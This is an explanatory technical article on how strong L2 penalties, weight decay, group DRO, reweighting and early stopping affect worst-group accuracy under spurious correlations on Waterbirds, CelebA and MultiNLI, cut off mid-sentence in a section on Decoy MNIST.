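# Strong L2 regularization and worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations

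## Proxy rules, groups and norm penalties

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in most of a model's training data but fails in some of it, or in data the model is later used on. Neural networks often learn such links because a rule based on one gets most training examples right. Since 2019, researchers have studied how the L2 penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the size of the network's weights, affects accuracy on the examples where the rule fails.

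Much of this research uses Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A network that looked only at the background would therefore label 95% of the training images correctly and mislabel the other 240 or so.

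### Groups and exceptions

A proxy rule predicts the label from something that tends to accompany it, such as classifying a bird by its background. The background is the spurious attribute. The core feature is the bird's own appearance, including its bill, feet and plumage, which determines the label whatever the background. Training images on which the proxy rule gives the wrong answer, such as a gull in a bamboo forest or a sparrow over the ocean, are exceptions, or minority examples.

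A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups of very unequal size. Only 56 examples are waterbirds on land. Working back from the 95% figure gives about 180 landbirds on water, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land.

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, define its mirror image, the worst-group error of a model w:

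$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\big]$$

Here g runs over the groups, and the 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Researchers need this measure because an average can hide errors on small groups. The pure background rule has an average training accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A model could mislabel all 56 waterbirds on land and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

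### Perfect fit and memorization

Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the whole training set. If training runs long enough, they reach a perfect fit, called interpolation, with no training errors and a training loss near zero.

A network can fit the Waterbirds training set perfectly by learning to recognize the birds, which would also help it classify new photographs. It can also do so by using the background rule for the 4,555 images where that works and memorizing each exception through its quirks, such as a patch of glare or the shape of one branch. Those quirks would not help it classify a new photograph of a gull in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, use "memorization" informally to mean fitting minority examples by patterns that do not generalize.

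Both networks have 100% training accuracy in every group, but they differ in their generalization gap, which is a model's loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. In the memorizing network, the gap is small for landbirds on land and very large for waterbirds on land.

### Three things to minimize

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all n training examples. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and θ stands for all the network's weights:

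$$\text{ERM:}\quad \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight, usually the inverse of the frequency of its group. If $\hat p_g$ is the share of training examples in group g, and $g_i$ is the group of example i, then

$$\text{Reweighting:}\quad \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

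On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4, so that every group has the same total weight. Instead of weighting the losses, Sagawa and colleagues sampled from every group with equal probability in their 2019 experiments, which is equivalent on average.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization over groups) minimizes the average loss of the worst-off group:

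$$\text{Group DRO:}\quad \min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g. The name comes from a more general idea: prepare for the worst test distribution in some set of plausible ones. If that set contains every possible mixture of the groups, the worst mixture always consists of a single group, and the problem reduces to the maximum above.

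This example compares two rules by training error, which is easier to follow than a smooth loss. The first is the background rule, and the second recognizes birds but errs on 10% of the images in every group.

| Rule | ERM | Reweighting (scaled to an average over groups) | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Bird only, 10% error in each group | 10% | 10% | 10% |

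The background rule ranks ahead under ERM but far behind under reweighting and group DRO. Both of those methods need a group label for each training example, but the finished model does not need them at test time.

Reweighting and group DRO are closely related but not equivalent. Reweighting fixes its weights in advance from group sizes. Group DRO's training algorithm shifts weight towards whichever groups currently have high loss, so a small group that the network fits easily gets little weight. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. The proof does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. In their counterexample with two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights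 leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

The average, weighted average and maximum group losses favor different solutions only when the network cannot fit every training example. Once it fits them all with a loss near zero, all three are near zero, and a memorizing network satisfies group DRO as well as it satisfies ERM. Researchers are therefore interested in ways to keep a network from fitting the training data perfectly.

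### The L2 penalty

An L2 penalty adds a cost for large weights to whichever of the three objectives is in use. Call that objective L:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The term ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. Gradient descent trains a network by moving the weights a small step against the gradient, with a step size η (the learning rate). The gradient of the penalty is 2λθ, so a single step is

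$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\big(\nabla L(\theta_t) + 2\lambda\theta_t\big) = (1-2\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Each training step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one, then applies the usual gradient update from the data. A weight shrinks towards zero unless these updates keep restoring it.

At ordinary settings the fading is very slow. The default λ for ResNet50, the 50-layer image network in the Waterbirds experiments, is 0.0001. With that default, Sagawa and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and trained on 128 images at a time for 300 passes through the data, or roughly 11,000 steps. If the data term vanished, the weights would shrink by about 0.2% over the run, by the formula above. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raises that to about 2%, which is still too little to prevent a perfect fit.

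A strong L2 penalty is one large enough to keep the model from fitting every training example. In practice, that often means hundreds or thousands of times the usual λ. Under the usual classification loss, the loss on an example approaches zero only as the network's score for the right label pulls far ahead of its scores for the others, which generally takes larger weights. Training with a penalty settles where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, at ∇L = −2λθ. The gradient of the loss is not zero there, so the network stops short of the lowest loss it could reach. Fitting a single odd photograph through its quirks also takes larger weights but lowers the loss on that photograph only, so a strong penalty can outweigh the gain.

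Batch normalization complicates this account. Many image networks, including ResNet50, rescale the signals between layers, so halving all the weights just before a rescaling doesn't change the output. The penalty then affects how much each training step changes the direction of the weights, as well as their size. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues had to pick a separate learning rate for each value of λ, so their comparisons between weak and strong penalties also vary the learning rate.

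### Weight decay, and a factor of two

Many papers and software libraries use "L2 penalty" and "weight decay" as synonyms. Strictly, weight decay involves no penalty at all. It shrinks the weights directly at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows when weight decay and an L2 penalty are equivalent. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches, weight decay of λ produces the same steps as a penalty of (λ′/2)‖θ‖² with λ′ = λ/η, where η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate while keeping the penalty fixed therefore also halves the decay per step. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (Chou, 2025) restricts the equivalence to SGD without modifications such as momentum.

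The mismatch is much worse for Adam, a popular optimizer that divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. When the penalty's gradient is part of the sum, Adam divides that too. Suppose two weights have the same value, but the loss gradient is typically 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. If the penalty term is small beside both, Adam shrinks the weight with the large gradients a hundred times less. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for optimizers of this kind no value of λ′ makes a penalty behave like weight decay. They proposed AdamW, which leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks all weights at the same rate:

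$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

In this formula, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW is now common for language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists λ = 0.1 as a typical value for training them. The effect of λ depends on the optimizer, so 0.1 here does not imply a strong penalty by the standards of the image experiments.

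Sagawa and colleagues write the L2 penalty as λ‖θ‖², whose gradient is 2λθ, while Loshchilov and Hutter write it as (λ/2)‖θ‖², whose gradient is λθ. PyTorch's SGD optimizer follows the second convention, because its `weight_decay` setting adds λθ to the gradient before momentum. The sample commands for the Sagawa and colleagues code pass 0.0001 to a setting of the same name. If the code passes this value unchanged to the optimizer, the λ they report also follows the second convention, and their formula overstates the penalty by a factor of two. This difference matters little when varying λ over several orders of magnitude, but it matters when copying a value from a formula into code.

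The experiments use SGD with momentum for the image networks, so "L2 penalty" is accurate there. They use AdamW for the text model, where the corresponding setting applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of adding an L2 penalty to the loss.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before the network fits the training data perfectly. Some researchers fix a small number of epochs (passes through the data) in advance. Others track accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out of training, and keep the model from the best epoch. Sagawa and colleagues did both in different experiments. When they picked the best epoch, they used worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation set.

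Early stopping and the L2 penalty both limit how closely a network can fit its training data. The networks here start from weights pretrained on a larger general dataset. Early stopping keeps the weights near their pretrained values, whereas the L2 penalty pulls them away from those values and towards zero.

### The three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues ran their comparisons on three datasets, and later researchers have gone on using them.

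| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word present or absent | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |

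The creators of Waterbirds cut birds out of photographs from a standard collection of bird species, using pixel-level outlines, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. Unlike in the training set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. To report average accuracy, the creators weighted the groups back to their training proportions. They also warned that a real validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier.

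In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, the correlation between gender and hair colour occurs naturally. The task is to classify a person's hair as blond or "dark", which means not blond. Few of the men are blond, so a network can classify most of them correctly with the rule that men are not blond. The rule fails on the 1,387 blond men in the training set.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and BERT, a pretrained language model, has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences and often used negations to write contradictions. The proxy rule is to answer "contradiction" on seeing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". It fails on a pair like "The shop stayed shut all day" and "Nobody bought anything in the shop that day", where the second sentence follows from the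 first. The official test set is accessible only through online leaderboards, which don't report accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

In each dataset, the researchers knew the proxy beforehand and labelled every training example with it. These conditions are favourable, because a network trained on ordinary data may rely on a proxy that nobody has identified.

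### Off the proxy rule, or towards it?

When the penalty is strong enough to rule out a perfect fit, the model must fit some training examples poorly, and the objective determines which. Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land carry a little over 1% of the weight in the average loss, so keeping the background rule and misclassifying them adds little to it. Under reweighting or group DRO, the same 56 images can count for as much as 3,500 landbirds on land. Because the penalty discourages memorizing them, the way to classify them correctly is to use features of the bird. On this reasoning, the penalty helps when combined with group weights and may do harm without them.

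A weaker penalty that still allows a perfect fit favors small weights among the many networks that fit every example. The network with the smallest weights (the minimum-norm classifier, in the linear case) might use the core feature. It might equally use the background and memorize the 240 exceptions, if that takes smaller weights than recognizing several thousand birds. A norm penalty could therefore push a network either away from the proxy rule or towards it.

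## Experiments that vary the strength of the penalty

The direct way to find out whether a penalty helps or hurts each group is to train the same network with several values of λ and compare its accuracy on each group. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) began with the more basic question of whether weighting the loss changes anything once a network can fit all of its training data.

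### Class weights that wear off

Byrd and Lipton trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 training images of each. The data had no spurious attribute. In 17 versions of the experiment, they weighted the loss by class, from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. They trained each version with nine random seeds for 1,000 epochs, far beyond the point of perfect fit, and tracked the share of test images that the network labelled "dog".

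Early in training, a heavier weight on dogs made the network label more images "dog". The differences then shrank, and by the end most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from the unweighted one. When each of the 17 weightings was represented by a majority vote over its seeds, 82% of them gave the same label on an average test image. With the weights held fixed, 78% of the seeds agreed. Majority votes vary less than single runs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but changing the weights mattered little more than changing the seed. The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

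An L2 penalty with λ = 0.001 restored part of the effect of the class weights, but dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not. Byrd and Lipton suspected that this was because the L2 penalty limits the size of the network's weights and dropout doesn't. Without such a limit, a network that already fits its data can keep lowering the loss by scaling its weights up. In linear models, this growth leads to a boundary that does not depend on the class weights (a later section explains why).

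Byrd and Lipton were not satisfied with the L2 penalty as a remedy, calling it "(seemingly) the wrong abstraction" for the job. Someone who wants mistakes on dogs to count four times as much as mistakes on cats has to find the λ that produces that ratio, and the theory gives no way to calculate it.

They also found that a residual network (the family that includes ResNet50) still responded to the class weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalization, but not without it. When they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, runs with the most extreme class weights took over 100 epochs to settle. BERT fine-tuning usually stops after three or four epochs, so it ends while the class weights still have an effect.

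*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated much of this with the same architecture, three seeds and 500 epochs. The class weights again lost their effect, after about 230 epochs, and λ = 0.001 again restored some of it. These results held only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. Vo then discarded images until one class outnumbered the other by 4, 8 or 16 to 1, and weighted the loss to compensate. The weights did not correct the imbalance, and adding the L2 penalty made no difference.

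This is a small single-author preprint, and Vo asks for more experiments, suggesting that the different sizes of the reduced training sets may have affected the result. A simpler possibility is that a penalty of 0.001 was too weak, and Vo tried no other value. But the failure matters here because it occurred with unequal groups, which are the reason for weighting the loss on Waterbirds or CelebA.

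### How group DRO moves its weights

The training algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues proposed for group DRO keeps a number $q_g$ for each group, with all of them adding up to one. At each step it picks a group g at random, draws an example (x, y) from that group, and raises the group's number according to the loss on that example:

$$q'_g = q^{(t-1)}_g \exp\!\big(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta^{(t-1)};(x,y))\big), \qquad q^{(t)} = \frac{q'}{\sum_{g'} q'_{g'}}$$

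It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the network's weights, scaled by the group's new share:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta_\theta\, q^{(t)}_g\, \nabla \ell(\theta^{(t-1)};(x,y))$$

Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are separate step sizes. The update on $q$ is called exponentiated gradient ascent because it increases the loss by multiplying $q$ instead of adding to it.

Suppose there are four groups, each with a starting group weight of 0.25, and $\eta_q$ = 0.01. Three groups have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2. After 100 draws from each group, the three easy groups' weights have grown by a factor of 1.11 and the hard group's by 7.39. After rescaling, the hard group holds 69% of the total weight. If the network then learns to fit everything and all four losses drop to 0.001, another 100 draws from each group multiply each weight by only about 1.001. The groups'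 shares barely change, and the gradients they scale are close to zero. Group DRO can therefore influence training only while some group still has a substantial loss.

An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They proved that, for convex losses, their own algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over T steps. It adds less than 5% to the running time. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, where the evidence is experimental.

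### Default training, strong penalties and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI, each under ERM and group DRO. The default runs lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. On the image datasets, they also tested a strong L2 penalty, raising λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Separate early-stopped runs lasted one epoch on the image datasets (about 38 steps on Waterbirds) and three on MultiNLI.

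| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
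| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With the default penalty, the networks fit nearly all the training data, and group DRO and ERM both have a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. With a strong penalty, group DRO reaches 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. Average accuracy changes little. For example, group DRO's average test accuracy on CelebA is 94.7% with the default penalty and 93.5% with the strong one.

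In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the strong penalty shrank the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group, as intended, from about 59 points to 3 under ERM and 7 under group DRO. But a small gap only means that test accuracy is close to training accuracy, and under ERM both were low. Training accuracy on the worst group fell from 99.9% to 40.4%.

On Waterbirds, the strong penalty cut the worst-group test accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%. Anyone tuning λ by average accuracy could easily have missed the drop. On CelebA, the fall in worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8% is too small to mean much, since the test set has only 180 blond men and the difference amounts to six photographs.

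After one epoch, the ERM network classified 6.7% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, so it had learned little beyond the background rule. After 300 epochs, it classified 60.0% correctly. It would not have improved so much on new photographs if it had only memorized the quirks of the 240 training exceptions to that rule. Fitting those exceptions seems to have forced it to learn something about birds, and a strong penalty under ERM removes that pressure along with the memorization.

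#### Group DRO without the strong penalty

On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy at the default settings, against 60.0% for ERM, although both networks had fitted every training image. This result doesn't support the common summary of this work, that group DRO helps only with strong regularization. Sampling error on the worst group is about two percentage points, so the difference is not due to an unlucky test set. It might still reflect chance differences between training runs, because the comparison gives no spread across seeds.

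Sagawa and colleagues wrote that default group DRO models "perform similarly" to ERM models, which is a fair description of CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, the two objectives led to different networks, though both fit the whole training set. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points over ERM without the strong penalty, and adding the penalty raised it by another 7.7.

#### BERT and the penalty

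Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalty strengths on MultiNLI, with λ from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than it was without a penalty.

The range of λ was wide enough that the penalty must have interfered with fitting at some values, and it still didn't help. Under AdamW, the decay per step depends on the learning rate, which started at 0.00002 and fell steadily to zero. Over a three-epoch run with 32 examples per step, decay alone would leave the weights at about 99.8% of their original size with λ = 0.01 and about 15% with λ = 10. Over 20 epochs, λ = 10 would shrink them almost to zero.

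One possible reason is that shrinking BERT's weights destroys what the network learned in pretraining before it stops the network from memorizing. BERT lacks the batch normalization that absorbs much of the shrinkage in ResNet50. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Early stopping did work on MultiNLI, raising group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while ERM stayed at 66.0%. It also worked at least as well as the strong penalty on both image datasets. Some of the early-stopped networks were more accurate on test images than on training images (86.0% against 74.2% for group DRO on Waterbirds), probably because the training figures include predictions from the start of the single epoch, when the network had barely been trained. Sagawa and colleagues were cautious about these runs because the group losses had not settled when training ended.

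### Group sizes and the comparison with reweighting

Even with a strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a train-test gap of 15.4 points under group DRO, against 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues responded by adding a handicap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{ \text{average training loss of group } g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

C is a constant they tuned, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. The term represents the generalization gap they expected for the group. This gap tends to be larger for small groups.

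Setting C = 2, which gave the best validation accuracy on Waterbirds, adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,500 landbirds on land. Training minimizes the largest of these totals, so the small group's loss has to be about 0.23 lower than the large group's for their totals to be equal. Under ERM, the same term would only add a constant to the average loss, so it would not affect training.

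Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4 the adjustment was too large, so the small groups did better and the large ones did worse. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, which amounts to two more blond men classified correctly out of 180. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 training examples, so the adjustments differ much less between groups than they do on Waterbirds.

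These comparisons use hand-picked settings. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a tuned comparison between ERM, reweighting and group DRO. For each method, they searched over λ (three values per image dataset) and the number of epochs, and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. This procedure relies on group labels (see the section on benchmarks). For group DRO they also searched over C, but only at one λ per dataset, so that they would not try many more settings for it than for the other methods. The figures are worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation due to the size of the test group in brackets.

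| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the image datasets, most of the gain comes from giving the groups equal weight, with a penalty or early stopping to keep the effect of the weighting from fading. Group DRO beats reweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, or about 2 and 1.5 standard deviations respectively if the errors are independent. The bracketed errors don't include variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

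On MultiNLI, reweighting had lower average accuracy than ERM and did not improve worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues thought that it gave the rare group too much weight. Group DRO gives such a group less weight once its loss is low.

These experiments assume that someone has labelled the right groups. In a supplementary test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups in all. Group DRO with the strong penalty still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ERM. Wearing lipstick is very closely correlated with gender in celebrity photographs, so this test covers only a mild error in choosing the groups.

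### The learning rate changed too

The default and strong-penalty rows of the first table differ in learning rate as well as in λ. For each λ, Sagawa and colleagues used the highest learning rate that still trained stably, and on Waterbirds that rate fell from 0.001 to 0.00001 as λ rose from 0.0001 to 1.0.

How strong was the strong penalty, then? The earlier estimate of how far the default penalty shrinks the weights, with no push from the loss, extends to the other settings. Assume momentum of 0.9, batches of 128 and 300 epochs throughout (the paper states the number of epochs only for the default runs), or roughly 11,000 steps. Momentum multiplies the shrinkage by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the fraction of the weights that survives is

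$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\eta\,\lambda\,T}{1-0.9}\Big)$$

with T the number of steps.

| λ | Learning rate | Shrinkage per step, with momentum | Weights left after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | about a third |
| 1.0 | 0.00001 | 0.01% | about a third |

The table uses PyTorch's convention for λ. The paper's formula makes the decay twice as strong for the same λ. With that formula, the last column would be 98% in the first row, matching the earlier estimate, and about 10% in the other two rows.

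The strong penalty therefore has a substantial effect. But raising λ by a factor of 10,000 raised the shrinkage per step by a factor of only 100, because the learning rate fell by a factor of 100. The gradient step on the loss also became 100 times smaller. Going from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1.0 doesn't change the shrinkage per step and only makes the gradient steps on the loss smaller.

A smaller learning rate can limit fitting by itself, because it keeps the network closer to its pretrained weights, much as early stopping does. A run with the default λ of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.00001 would separate this effect from that of the penalty, but the Waterbirds experiments don't include one because they pair each λ with its own learning rate.

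Despite this confound, the contrast between 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO holds whatever kept the networks from fitting perfectly, because the two methods share the same learning rate within each setting. The confound is also milder on CelebA, where the learning rate fell by a factor of 10 while λ rose by a factor of 1,000. By the same calculation over 50 epochs, the CelebA weights would keep about 99% of their size under the default penalty and about half under the strong one. Group DRO improved more on CelebA, from 41.1% to 86.7%.

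#### What batch normalization does to the penalty

Batch normalization was the reason for changing the learning rate, and a few lines of algebra show why. Let w be the weights feeding into a normalized layer. Since multiplying them by a constant c > 0 leaves the output unchanged, it leaves the loss unchanged too, and differentiating gives

$$L(cw) = L(w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

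Weights half the size receive gradients twice as large, and a step of size η turns the direction of w by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

This ratio is the effective learning rate. The penalty raises it by shrinking ‖w‖, so a strong penalty makes a normalized layer learn faster rather than making it simpler.

This is why a strong penalty needs a small learning rate. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the weights would shrink by about 1% per step. They would halve in about 70 steps, which would quadruple the effective learning rate, and the rate would keep rising until training became unstable. At η = 0.00001, the effective rate starts at a hundredth of its value in the default run. If the weights shrink to a third of their size, it rises ninefold, to a little under a tenth of that value. With the doubled decay, it would nearly reach the default run's value. These are upper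 limits on the rise, because in real training the gradient steps on the loss also increase the norm of the weights.

The penalty can still keep a network from fitting its data, but only through the layers that batch normalization does not cover. The most obvious is the final layer, which turns features into class scores. Nothing rescales those scores afterwards, so the final layer still needs large weights to bring the loss near zero. Byrd and Lipton found that these weights stayed large even in networks with batch normalization. A strong penalty keeps them small, which prevents the loss from getting near zero.

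### Learning rates and batch sizes as regularizers

The learning rate can also affect proxy rules even without a penalty. SGD computes each step from a small random batch, so its steps are noisy. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch gives that noise more influence on where training ends up. Researchers call the resulting tendency to reach some solutions over others implicit regularization, because it doesn't come from a term in the loss.

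*On the Role of Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes gains in robustness to spurious correlations to the implicit regularization of stochastic gradient descent, and finds that this effect strengthens with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Gradient descent on the full training set, which lacks the noise from sampling batches, did not improve robustness and could increase reliance on the spurious feature. The paper proves the effect for linear models and reports it for deep networks on several benchmarks.

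If that is right, the strong-penalty runs on Waterbirds should have had weaker implicit regularization, because their learning rate was 100 times lower. Part of ERM's fall from 60.0% to 21.3% might then come from the lower learning rate and not from the penalty, while group DRO's rise from 76.9% to 84.6% would have happened in spite of it. Batch normalization complicates this, since the effective learning rate was rising throughout the strong-penalty run. The published numbers are not enough to separate these effects, so I would not treat ERM's fall as a clean measurement of what λ does.

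### Train-test gaps under other kinds of regularization

If the penalty works by keeping the train-test gap small, then other methods that do the same should give the same results. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, tested this with differentially private training, a technique designed to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset. It clips the gradient of each example to a maximum size and adds random noise to the total. This limits the influence of any single example on the trained network, which also makes it harder for the network to memorize that example.

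They trained ResNet50 on CelebA for 50 epochs without an L2 penalty or early stopping. These are the accuracies on blond men:

| Training | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 99% | 42% |
| Loss weighted by group | 99% | 49% |
| Sampling balanced by group | 100% | 38% |
| Private training | 41% | 29% |
| Private training with balanced sampling | 96% | 85% |

Private training follows the same pattern as strong L2. Weighting or balanced sampling does little for a network that fits all its training data. Private training alone shrinks the gap but lowers accuracy on blond men. Only combining private training with weighting or balanced sampling helps them, and it lowers accuracy on dark-haired men to 92%, from 100% with ordinary SGD.

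Private training has a theorem behind it that the L2 penalty lacks. Kulynych and colleagues proved that if training satisfies privacy level ε (smaller is stricter), then for any group the expected difference between training and test accuracy is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.5 this allows a gap of about 24 points, and at ε = 2 about 76. In their comparisons of private training with and without balanced sampling on CelebA, ε ran from 2 to 12, where the bound promises almost nothing. The small gaps that they measured are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem makes plausible, and not something that it guarantees.

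They also varied the regularizers one at a time. The gap in worst-group accuracy on CelebA grew similarly as they relaxed the privacy level, lowered weight decay, or trained for longer. Further experiments on weight decay, with balanced sampling on CelebA and two other image datasets, showed that a well-chosen value could narrow the gap. In these experiments, the gap could open very early in training, and worst-group test accuracy could swing widely between epochs.

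Kulynych and colleagues then replaced the L2 penalty with Gaussian noise on the gradients, without clipping, and tuned both. On CelebA, noise reached 84.9% and L2 82.4% with balanced sampling, 88.5% and 89.0% with weighted losses, and 83.3% and 84.5% with group DRO. On MultiNLI with group DRO, noise reached 78.0% and L2 75.9%. These differences are mostly small, and they warn against reading much into the order of the methods. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, and they saw validation and test accuracy differ by up to 5 points. Noise did about as well as L2 without penalizing the size of the weights, so a small norm seems to be one of several ways to prevent a perfect fit.

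Kulynych and colleagues reached 73.0% accuracy on the worst CelebA group using plain SGD with no group weights, but with tuned weight decay and early stopping. ERM reached only 47.8% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Kulynych and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, while Sagawa and colleagues used 0.0001 or less and batches of 128. Implicit regularization would help more with the higher learning rate and smaller batches, but the two teams also split the data differently and searched over different values of λ. The gap suggests that how much a penalty harms ERM depends on the rest of the training recipe.

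### Weight decay without exceptions in the data

Every experiment above gives the network some training examples that break the proxy rule. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, came across the effects of weight decay in a setting without such examples. Their Decoy MNIST dataset consists of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images, each digit has its own patch shade, so a network can classify every image correctly from the patch alone. In the test images, the shade is random.

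Their subject was a family of methods in which someone marks the irrelevant pixels of an image with a mask, and training penalizes the network for being sensitive to them. The standard version minimizes

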